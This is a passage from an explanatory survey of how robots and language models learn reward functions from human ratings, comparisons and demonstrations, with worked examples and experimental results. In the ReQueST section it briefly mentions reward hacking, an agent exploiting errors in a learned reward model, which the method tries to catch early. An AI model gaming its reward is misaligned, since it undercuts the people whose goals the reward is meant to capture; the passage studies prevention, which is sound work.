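where s(o) is the standard deviation of the predicted reward for outcome o, σ is the estimated error of the person's ratings, and λ is a threshold that the designer sets. After each new rating, the robot updates the model and looks for another candidate. (Daniel and colleagues write the ratio as σ(o)/√β. Their algorithm table leaves out the square root, but only the version in the text compares two standard deviations.) By the formula above, a threshold of 1.3 means that the robot asks only if the rating would provide at least 0.71 bits about that outcome's reward.

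### Two ratings by hand

In the coffee example, the outcome of a trajectory is its pair of distances from the laptop and the person. Let the arm begin by expecting a reward of 5 for every trajectory, with a standard deviation of 2. Let the covariance between two trajectories be

k(o, o′) = 4 · exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 8)

Here ‖o − o′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two outcomes, in tens of centimetres. The covariance is 2.43 for A and C, 1.15 for B and C, and 0.42 for A and B. Let the user's error σ be 1 and the threshold λ be 1.5.

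The user rates B first and gives it a 6, one point more than the arm expected. The new prediction for any trajectory o is

μ(o) = 5 + [k(o, B) / (4 + 1)] · (6 − 5)

s²(o) = 4 − k(o, B)² / (4 + 1)

The 4 + 1 is the arm's variance plus the variance of the user's error. For B the covariance is 4, so the prediction rises by 0.8 to 5.8. It does not reach 6 because the user may have been too generous. The prediction for C rises a little, to 5.23, and the one for A hardly changes.

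Let the arm choose its next question by the upper confidence bound, adding one standard deviation to each prediction. C scores 5.23 + 1.93 = 7.16, A scores 7.07 and B scores 6.69. C wins, and its ratio s/σ of 1.93 is above the threshold, so the arm asks. The user gives C a 7. With two ratings, the update becomes a small matrix calculation:

μ(o) = 5 + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**r**

s²(o) = 4 − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

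The vector **k** holds the covariances of o with B and C, and **r** holds the two ratings minus 5, which are 1 and 2. The matrix **K** has 5 on its diagonal and 1.15, the covariance of B and C, in the other two places. The predictions, with their standard deviations, develop like this:

| Trajectory | True reward | Before any rating | After B gets a 6 | After C gets a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 5.00 ± 2.00 | 5.08 ± 1.99 | 5.96 ± 1.68 |
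| B | 5.8 | 5.00 ± 2.00 | 5.80 ± 0.89 | 5.89 ± 0.89 |
| C | 6.8 | 5.00 ± 2.00 | 5.23 ± 1.93 | 6.63 ± 0.89 |

Now A has the highest score, 7.6 against 7.5 for C. Its ratio is 1.68, so the arm asks about A as well. The arm overrates A only because A resembles C, so the question is useful. A new run that passed 45 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person would have a ratio of 0.98. The arm would not ask about it, because the rating of C already provides most of the information that a rating of the new run would.

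### From a simulated arm to a real hand

Daniel and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. The true reward was 1,000 at the target and fell with distance. A programmed expert reported this reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. If rewards are spread evenly over 1,000 points, each rating provides about 3.6 bits, close to the top of Miller's range. The learning curves were similar when a human gave the ratings on a vertical bar.

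The four acquisition functions led to similar final performance but used very different numbers of ratings. The upper confidence bound used especially many, while probability of improvement used the fewest and ended with slightly lower rewards. Raising the threshold λ from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved the number of ratings but moderately reduced performance. At thresholds around ten times higher, the arm failed to learn the task.

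They also compared ratings with demonstrations, using IRL for the demonstrations. The arm had to pass through one or two given points, and each rating or demonstration counted as one interaction. The average rewards were:

| | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point, demonstrations | 983.0 | 977.3 | 984.0 |
| Two points, ratings | 970.7 | 998.0 | 999.1 |
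| Two points, demonstrations | 994.1 | 996.0 | 996.0 |

IRL performed best only with two points and five interactions. A plausible reason is that a single demonstration shows roughly where both points are, while a rating gives one number for the whole movement. With more interactions, ratings overtook demonstrations. But the demonstrations were deliberately imperfect, missing the points by up to 0.1 units, which may explain why more of them helped so little. Counting interactions also doesn't account for the extra effort a demonstration usually takes compared with a rating.

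The main test was on a real robot, a five-fingered hand on an arm, which learned to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera and no information about the box. It recorded the outcome of each grasp as the forces at its fingertips, and the person rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts, with λ set to 3, and learned a good grasp. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third.

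The third trial needed more questions because a joint in the robot's thumb failed after about 80 attempts. The robot could no longer perform the grasp it had learned and had to look for another. The new attempts produced forces unlike those in earlier attempts, so its uncertainty rose and it asked more questions, even though nobody had programmed it to detect a fault.

For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a simple reward function that aimed for a certain total force. With it the robot learned to lift the box but tilted it, whereas the person's ratings had taught it to keep the box level. The reward model learned from the first trial's ratings also worked for a new object, a wooden pestle, which the robot learned to grasp without any more ratings. This worked because the model based its rewards on fingertip forces, which are similar for objects of similar size.

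Six ratings is an impressively small number for a grasp that was hard to score with a formula, but it comes from a single trial. Daniel and colleagues state in the 2015 version of the work that they were the human experts. They knew how the method worked and what a good grasp looked like, so the experiment does not show how well the method learns from an ordinary user's ratings.

### Asking only if the answer would change the policy

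The 2015 article also replaces the acquisition functions. The older ones can keep asking about the reward model after the policy has stopped changing, when the answers no longer make a difference. Daniel and colleagues therefore score a question by its expected policy divergence:

1. For each candidate outcome, the robot imagines a rating somewhat above its prediction, adds it to the data and works out how it would then update its policy.
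2. It does the same for a rating somewhat below the prediction.
3. It measures how far each of these policies is from the one it would adopt without the rating. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.
4. It asks about the outcome with the largest average divergence, provided that this exceeds a threshold.

On the simulated arm, this method earned about the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer ratings, and it stopped asking for ratings after about 400 attempts, when the policy had settled. In a simulated task where the robot had to swing a pendulum upright, it needed less than half as many ratings. A real robot learned the same task in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings. The method needs more computation, however, because it has to try out a policy update for each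 possible rating it considers. A reward model trained this way may also be poor in regions that the current policy never visits, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse it for another task.

### Rating behaviour that never happened

A robot that can only ask about its own attempts has to do something dangerous before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by having the system invent the trajectories it asks about. The method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses this model to construct trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each label stands for a fixed reward, such as 1, 0 or −10, and the system trains a group of neural networks to predict the labels. An agent then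 plans its actions using the learned rewards and the environment model.

ReQueST constructs a trajectory τ by searching for the maximum of

J(τ) + c · log p(τ)

The acquisition function J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, and p(τ) is how probable it is according to the model. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too low, the person may see something that makes no sense. If it is too high, the system cannot construct unusual situations. ReQueST uses four acquisition functions in turn:

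| What the trajectory maximises | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | To get labels where the reward model is uncertain |
| Predicted reward | To find behaviour that the reward model wrongly considers good |
| Negative predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behaviour |
| Difference from earlier questions | To cover the range of possible behaviour |

The second function addresses reward hacking by finding errors in the reward model before an agent has been trained to exploit them. In one experiment, an agent on a flat map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first labels came from demonstrations that led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction would be better. ReQueST constructed a state in the far corner, and the simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error.

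Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on this map, a car racing game and handwritten digit recognition. The method's final performance was at least twice that of methods in which users judged only real trajectories. On the map, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The other methods learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

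The map was designed to produce such a contrast. In training, the agent started far from the trap and rarely came across it, but in the test the agent started close to it. When training and test began in the same place, asking about real trajectories worked at least as well, on the map and with the digits. In the racing game, ReQueST did better even though training and test were identical, mainly because the other methods seldom showed the user a car leaving the road. Leaving out the questions about trajectories with low predicted rewards reduced performance most in this game.

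The method also may not be safe while the system is learning its model of the environment. In the racing game, the system learned this model by taking random actions, which can be dangerous. On the map, the experimenters supplied the rules of movement. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same model can be reused for many tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random actions. The safety benefit is also not specific to asking for numbers. It comes from inventing trajectories, and Reddy and colleagues note that people could also compare these instead of labelling them.

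### Why the Darmstadt group switched to comparisons

Daniel and colleagues worked mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt. A few years later, researchers there returned to grasping, again with Jan Peters as a co-author, this time using comparisons. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018) describe the earlier work as perhaps the closest to theirs. They give two reasons for the change: existing evidence suggests that comparisons are more reliable than scores, and people prefer comparing when they teach robots.

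The master's thesis behind the project, Pinsler's *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences* (2017), lists three problems with ratings. People give too much weight to what they see first (anchoring), their standards drift over time, and different people use the same scale differently.

These problems are harder to deal with than the random error in the noise model. Suppose the coffee user gives B a 6, then becomes one point stricter and gives C a 6 instead of a 7. The two trajectories now have the same rating, and the model cannot detect that the user's standard has changed. If the user had compared B with C directly, the same strictness would have applied to both. But comparisons still change if the user's priorities do, for example if they start to care more about the laptop and less about the person.

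Pinsler and colleagues kept much of the earlier design. Their robot still evaluates outcomes with a Gaussian process and asks for a comparison only if the expected information exceeds a threshold. They added a second learned reward model, which predicts from the planned movement how good the outcome will be, so that the robot can choose between several types of grasp before trying one. In simulation, its success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts. Pinsler reports in the thesis that, on a larger set of objects, the rate rose only from about 50% to 53% over 500 attempts.

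This does not show that comparisons work better than ratings for grasping. A program generated all the preferences, and neither the article nor the thesis tests a version with ratings. The Darmstadt researchers changed formats because of what psychologists and other roboticists had found.

### Ratings as ordered classes

More recent work on ratings has mostly given up fine scales. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a person puts each trajectory into one of a few classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". White and colleagues repeat the one-bit argument and add that a person comparing two poor trajectories cannot say that both are bad.

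Their reward model adds up the predicted rewards along a trajectory and rescales the totals to lie between 0 and 1. Boundaries B₀, B₁, … divide this range into classes, and the probability that the person chooses class i for a trajectory with rescaled total R̃ is

P(class i) ∝ exp(−k · (R̃ − Bᵢ) · (R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only when R̃ lies between a class's two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k describes how consistent the person is. With boundaries at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 and k = 30, a trajectory with a total of 0.7 has a 6% probability of being rated "bad", 86% of "ok" and 8% of "good".

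The program sets the boundaries so that the model puts as many trajectories into each class as the person did. If someone calls 60 of 100 trajectories bad, the 60 with the lowest totals go into the bottom class. This largely deals with the third of Pinsler's objections, because a strict rater and a lenient one get different boundaries. It does not help if one person becomes stricter halfway through. The system chooses its questions by how much several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did for comparisons.

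No single number of classes works best for every task. Using simulated ratings, White and colleagues got better results with five or six classes than with comparisons when teaching a two-legged walker. For a four-legged robot, however, two or three classes worked better than more. They suspect that the evenly spaced boundaries in their simulation caused this.

Later methods try to learn more from the same ratings. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object that the training procedure treats classes as unrelated labels, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. They train the reward model to predict both the class and a number derived from it, and the program learns how much weight to give each. This outperformed the original method in six simulated tasks, but all the ratings were synthetic. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*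 (2025) also uses rated trajectories to guide the policy directly, steering it further away from those with lower ratings.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, identify a different flaw. In the formula above, the probability of a class is highest in the middle of its range, so training pushes all "good" trajectories towards the same total, even if some are much better than others. They prove that the person's true reward function may therefore not be among the best solutions.

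Their own method, R4, does without boundaries. At each training step it draws one trajectory from every class, ranks them by predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between rank and class. Suppose the coffee user calls A bad (class 0), B ok (class 1) and C good (class 2), while the model ranks B lowest, A second and C highest. The ranks of A and B are each off by one, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. The penalty disappears once the order is right, however large or small the gaps between the predicted rewards are. (The actual program uses a smoothed version of the ranks, because a neural network cannot learn from ranks that jump.)

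R4 thus uses ratings as an efficient way of collecting comparisons. If a person sorts 100 trajectories evenly into four classes, the classes imply an order for 3,750 pairs, although these are far from independent. R4 ignores how strongly the person prefers one class to another, so it loses one of the original advantages of numbers. Its mathematical guarantees assume that the person never puts a worse trajectory into a higher class than a better one.

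Ratings from real people are messier than simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to give 100 ratings each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using as many classes as they liked. People chose to use between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes had only one trajectory. They also often gave different ratings to trajectories with nearly the same score under the task's built-in reward function. Even so, agents trained with R4 learned faster and collected more reward than agents trained on the same ratings with White and colleagues' method, and they did almost as well as agents trained with R4 on simulated ratings. The participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

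## The case for asking people to demonstrate

People who compare or rate can only judge behaviour that the system has already produced or simulated. If all of it is bad, their answers show which attempts are less bad, but the system still has to find good behaviour itself. A demonstration provides a good example at the start, and nobody has to prepare candidates for the person to judge.

A demonstration also contains a choice at every step. In a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, each choice can carry up to log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so a route of 20 steps can carry up to 46 bits, while a comparison can carry only one. Most steps are predictable once the goal is clear, so much of this is not information about the reward. Even so, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge that a comparison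 generally provides less information per question than a demonstration, but is a useful alternative where good demonstrations are hard to give.

People often produce demonstrations without being asked, for example when they drive. But everyday driving rarely includes the dangerous situations in which good driving matters most. In active inverse reinforcement learning (active IRL), the learner therefore chooses the situations in which to request a demonstration.

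### Copying behaviour or learning the reward

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the person's action in each state and learns no reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for the reward function that explains the actions. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) describes this as inferring the "reason" behind the behaviour.

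The difference matters when circumstances change. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, an arm that has copied the user's detour may repeat it, even though the detour now leads past the laptop. An arm that has learned the weights can plan a new route. But IRL requires a model of how actions change the environment, and finding the best behaviour for each candidate reward function takes a lot of computation.

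### One step of active IRL

Lopes and colleagues published the first active learning method designed for IRL. Their human model is the step-by-step version of the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, as before, here under the reward function R and with the best possible actions afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The method then repeats these steps:

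1. It samples reward functions from its current belief.
2. For each sample, it computes the probability of every action in every state.
3. For each state and action, it sorts these probabilities into intervals, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and computes the entropy of the result. The entropy is zero if all the samples fall into one interval.
4. It averages the entropy over the actions and asks the person what to do in the state with the highest average.
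5. It adds the answer to the demonstrations and updates its belief.

In the coffee example, let the laptop-minded and the person-minded user again be equally likely. Let β be 5, and let Q be the reward of the route that an action leads to. At the start, all three routes are open. Once the arm has passed the turning for the detour, it can only go left, close to the laptop (route A), or right, close to the person (route B). On the last stretch, only one route remains.

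| Position of the arm | Laptop-minded user | Person-minded user | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Detour, 99% | Detour, over 99% | 0 |
| Past the turning | Right, 95% | Right, 5% | 1 bit |
| Last stretch | Straight on, 100% | Straight on, 100% | 0 |

The system asks the user what to do past the turning. If the user goes right, the probability that they care about the laptop rises from 50% to 95%. A complete demonstration from the start would have taught the system almost nothing, because either kind of user would have taken the detour.

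When the user has only two actions to choose from, the user's demonstration has the same probabilities as a comparison of route A with route B, so it is exactly as informative. The system does not have to show the user either route, but the user has to foresee where each turn would lead.

Lopes and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. In one problem, an agent on a line of 21 points had to find the highest point of a curve. The method asked about the points 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and could then determine the best action everywhere. This resembles binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that could contain the answer. On a 15 × 15 grid with a single unknown goal, the method needed about a third as many answers as random questioning to reach the same accuracy. Melo and Lopes (2013) later based another algorithm on this kind of binary search, in *Multi-class Generalized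 Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Choosing which squares to ask about brought no apparent advantage on a 10 × 10 grid where every square could have any reward, because an answer about one square gave little information about the others. Active IRL depends on assumptions that connect states, such as that rewards depend on a short list of features.

### Asking where a mistake would cost most

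Disagreement about what the person would do is not always important. The entropy is also high when the best action is clear but it is uncertain whether the person takes it 70% or 95% of the time. Entropy also does not measure how bad a wrong action would be.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by the possible loss instead. Their robot takes the most probable reward function and works out the best policy for it, π. For each sampled reward function R and each state s, it then computes what it would lose by following π if R were the true reward:

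loss(s, R) = V\*(s) − V^π(s)

V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R would earn from s, and V^π(s) is what π would earn. For each state, the robot sorts the losses and takes the 95th percentile, a measure that banks call value at risk. It asks about the state with the highest value at risk and stops when no state's value at risk exceeds a threshold, which the designer can express as a percentage of the best possible reward.

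Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee arm has a 30% chance of being wrong at one fork, where a mistake would mean a loss of 0.6, and a 10% chance at another, where the loss would be 5. Entropy is higher at the first fork (0.88 bits against 0.47), but value at risk is higher at the second (5 against 0.6). Value at risk can miss rare mistakes, though. If the chance of the more serious mistake were 4%, the 95th percentile of loss would be zero and the arm would not ask, however large the loss.

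In simulated 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, this method reduced the loss faster than Lopes and colleagues' method. In a grid where few states were informative, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero.

Brown and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 arrangements of the other objects, picked the one with the highest value at risk and asked where the item should go. Over 100 trials, it made smaller errors than a robot that picked arrangements at random. To give a demonstration in this task, a person only has to indicate a position, which takes hardly any skill.

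### One action, a correction or a whole trajectory

Asking for a single action gives the system the most control, but it can be awkward for the person. Bajgar and colleagues point out that driving in a simulator for a while is more natural than saying what one would do in a long series of unrelated snapshots. When the system asks for a full trajectory, however, it chooses only the starting state or the surroundings. In a correction, the robot acts first and the person changes part of what it did, for example by pushing the arm away from the laptop. This shows the system that the new route is better than the original, but it requires the robot to have made an attempt.

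A full trajectory is harder to value in advance, because the system does not know where the person will go. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate its information gain by simulation. For each possible starting state, their program samples reward functions, simulates the trajectories that an expert with each reward function might produce, and averages

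log P(τ | R) − log P(τ)

P(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory τ for an expert with reward function R, and P(τ) is the average of P(τ | R) over the sampled reward functions. The result is high when different reward functions lead to different trajectories.

In their simulated grids, one trajectory taught the system more than one action did. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and asking for that many separately chosen actions taught it more than one trajectory did. The better choice therefore depends on whether demonstrating a trajectory takes the person less time than giving the separate answers.

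An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues chose which trajectories to request by adding up how unpredictable the expert's actions were along each one. It failed completely in a grid with a "jail", a square the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choice is unpredictable but uninformative, and the method requested demonstrations from the jail every time. Volume removal has a similar flaw, and information gain avoids both.

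In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues combine information gain with the concern about costly mistakes. They want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it loses no more than ε compared with the best policy. Their program labels each action of the current policy "correct", "approximately correct" or "not correct", depending on how much better an alternative might be. It then requests the trajectory that should reveal most about these labels, ignoring any reward information that could not change the policy.

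They also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations:

4·h·|A|²·(|A| − 1)³·|S| / (δ·(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

Here |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, γ is the discount on future rewards, and h is the initial uncertainty about the labels. The limit is finite even for an expert who makes mistakes, and no earlier method had this guarantee. But it is far too loose for planning. For 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about nine trillion. In an experiment with 100 states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 single-action questions. On another grid, where the agent could start anywhere, Brown and colleagues' simpler method did about as well as the new ones.

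### Choosing the surroundings

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the system choose the whole environment in which the expert performs the task. A robotics laboratory might change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, which is easier than getting more of an expert's time.

For each environment P, the system computes a matrix H_P that measures how strongly the best policy there depends on each reward weight. If a weight does not affect the policy, demonstrations in P cannot reveal it. The system adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used, calls the total H, and picks the environment with the highest

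log det(I + H⁻¹·H_P)

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. Suppose the coffee arm has collected 10 units of information about the laptop weight and 1 about the person weight. A table layout that would add 5 units about the laptop scores ln(1 + 5/10) = 0.41. One that would add only 2 units about the person scores ln(1 + 2/1) = 1.10, so the arm asks for a demonstration there.

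In a test with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes achieved what took 100 when the system went through the mazes in turn. Villin and colleagues also compared IRL with copying, using 100 demonstrations from simulated experts. They then measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments (multiplied by 100 here):

| Method | Evenly varied training environments | Unevenly varied |
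|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Copying, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, chosen environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

IRL did worse than copying when there was a single training environment, and did better only when the demonstrations came from several. Choosing the environments helped much more when they varied unevenly.

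The maze result also depends on how the system models human behavior. The system often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then moved at random, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. A real person in such a maze might stand still, look for a gap or give up, and the system would misread all of these.

### What demonstrators leave out

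All these methods assume that a person's actions reflect everything they care about. But someone who concentrates on one feature may neglect another, and standard IRL would then infer that the neglected feature does not matter to them.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features the user neglected by checking how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup always passes about 50 centimetres from the laptop but anywhere between 20 and 70 from the person, the user was probably attending only to the laptop. The robot compares each feature's spread with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter, and a language model rules out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for the feature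 it named and a low β for the rest. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far.

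The improvement was small and depended largely on the weighting. Without different values of β, the demonstrations from people who had heard the explanation also made the reward function worse, by 0.017. When the weighting was applied to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. People who heard the explanation did focus on the named feature and let the others vary more. But their workload did not fall significantly, and only five of the twelve preferred this method. The experimenters had also ensured that the robot always named the right feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues object that asking for more demonstrations returns the work to someone who has already struggled with it, and they switch to comparisons at this point.

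### Skill, and the routes not taken

Advocates of comparisons stress that fast movements and robot arms with many joints are hard to demonstrate. One reply is that the demonstrator need not be perfect. The model of human behavior allows for occasional mistakes, so the learned policy can do better than the demonstrator. This works for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. If people drive more aggressively than they want a car to drive, more demonstrations will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong style. The other reply is to ask for something easier to demonstrate, such as one action or the final position of a vase.

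Demonstrations also reveal little about how bad the alternatives are. At β = 5, the laptop-minded user demonstrates the detour with probability 99.30%. If route A were 100 points worse because the cup would soak the laptop, the probability would be 99.33%. No realistic number of demonstrations could distinguish these cases, but a single rating of A might.

Lopes and colleagues note that imperfect demonstrators are more informative in this respect, because they make small mistakes more often than large ones and so gradually reveal how the actions rank. A system can also ask what to do when the best option is no longer available, as the coffee arm did past the turning. With either approach, the system learns little about an action so bad that nobody takes it.

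### Written and edited answers

For a language model, a demonstration is an answer that a person writes or edits. Developers mostly use these answers for supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains the model to reproduce them.

The main argument for demonstrations is that choosing among a model's answers does not help if they are all bad. In *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators worked on 21 prompts that asked for a description of an image. When they ranked four answers from the model, the best one was good enough to train on for only 11 prompts. When they could edit an answer instead, they continued until it was acceptable.

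Yang and colleagues also tested asking annotators to correct the model's output. The annotator finds the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) and replaces it, either by choosing one of the model's own alternatives or by typing. The model then rewrites everything after that point, and the annotator reads on to the next mistake. This resembles asking for a single action, except that the annotator decides where to give it.

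| | Ranking four answers | Editing by hand | Correcting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with a usable answer | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in perplexity | −1% | +36% | +1% |

Editing by hand raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, by 36%, so the model would be learning from text unlike its own. With token correction, the model still writes nearly everything. In the company's regular use of the tool, annotators typed only 0.9% of the tokens in accepted answers. Yang and colleagues built the tool themselves, though, and each method had its own software, so the study does not show how much of the saving comes from the method.

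How much more time and money a demonstration takes than a comparison depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a comparison takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned one comparison into about ten training pairs. Most of these pairs rest on the assumption that the rewritten passage is better, since the annotators had marked only the original.

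Developers also combine editing with other formats. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could improve the answer they had just preferred. *HelpSteer3* (2025) uses people's edits to train one model to revise answers in response to feedback and another to tell good edits from bad ones. The second model learns from comparisons between edits, so the edits serve as both demonstrations and preference data.

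## The case for combining the formats

Advocates of combining the formats want a system to choose, for each question, whether to ask for a comparison, a rating or a demonstration, by weighing what it expects to learn from the answer against the time and effort the person must spend. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, argue that demonstrations give a broad picture of what someone wants and that comparisons settle specific points that remain unclear.

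Suppose the coffee arm considers four possible users, all equally likely, who never make mistakes:

| User | Laptop weight | Person weight | Would demonstrate | Prefers A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-minded | 0.8 | 0.6 | C | B |
| Person-minded | 0.6 | 0.8 | C | A |
| Cares only about the laptop | 1 | 0 | B | B |
| Wants the cup near the laptop | −0.6 | 0.8 | A | A |

A demonstration gives 1.5 bits of information, because half of these users would show C, a quarter A and a quarter B. Comparing A with B gives 1 bit. If the user demonstrates C, they could still be either laptop-minded or person-minded. Another demonstration from the same start would not help, since both types would show C again, but comparing A with B would show which type the user is.

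The arm needs two questions if it uses only comparisons, and an average of 1.5 if it starts with a demonstration, counting the demonstration itself. Starting with a demonstration therefore reduces the person's total effort only if the demonstration takes less than 1.5 times as much effort as a comparison.

### Every answer as a choice

To weigh formats against each other, the system needs a human model that covers all of them. Jeon and colleagues supply one with reward-rational choice, which treats every answer as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory, because the reward function can only score trajectories. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

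P(c) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Answer | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself |
| Stop button | Pressing it or doing nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the run as planned |
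| Spoken instruction | Everything the person might have said | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| Written reward function | Every function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training with that function |

The formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model when the options are the two items in a comparison, and the Boltzmann model of demonstrations when the options are all possible trajectories. As β grows without limit, the answers reduce to inequalities between rewards. Choosing B over A implies only that R(B) ≥ R(A), while a demonstration implies an inequality for every trajectory the person did not take.

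Ratings fit the formula less neatly, because the options are numbers rather than different trajectories. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) maps every rating to the trajectory that the person rated. Taken literally, this gives all the numbers the same reward, so the formula predicts that people pick them at random. Jeon and colleagues have a workaround for the simplest ratings, reward and punishment. Citing experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations, they let a reward stand for what the robot did and a punishment for what the person had expected it to do. But the robot may never observe what the person expected. A system can also keep the Gaussian model for ratings and combine it with the models for other kinds of feedback, since Bayes' rule requires only a probability for each answer.

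To combine several answers, the system multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each format. This assumes that the answers are independent given the reward function. The system then chooses the next format by information gain, and it can also account for the effort each format takes. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were best later.

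They also point out that if people can choose the format, their choice is informative. Someone who stops a robot when they could have corrected its path probably thinks the whole plan is bad.

The same approach covers less familiar kinds of question. In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, a designer compares reward functions instead of trajectories, and the system selects which ones to offer. In comparative language feedback, which has a 2025 version with active learning, the user watches a trajectory and says how it should change, for example "stay further from the laptop". The user's comment identifies the feature that matters, which a choice between two trajectories doesn't do when they differ in several ways.

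### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues' method, DemPref, fixes the order in advance. The person gives one or more demonstrations, which set the robot's initial belief about the weights:

b₀(**w**) ∝ exp(β_D · **w** · ΣΦ(ξ)) · P(**w**)

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of a demonstration's feature values, the sum runs over the demonstrations, and β_D is their rationality parameter. The formula leaves out the Boltzmann model's sum over all possible trajectories, which also depends on the weights, so the result is only a rough starting point. In most experiments β_D was 0.02, while the rationality parameter for comparisons was 1. The low β_D limits how much a demonstration can shift the belief.

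The robot then asks for comparisons one at a time, always picking the one with the highest information gain, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each answer.

Bıyık and colleagues give a short proof that demonstrations should come first. The robot chooses which comparisons to ask for, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. It has no control over the demonstration itself, which would be the same whenever the robot asked for it. Starting with the demonstration therefore provides at least as much total information.

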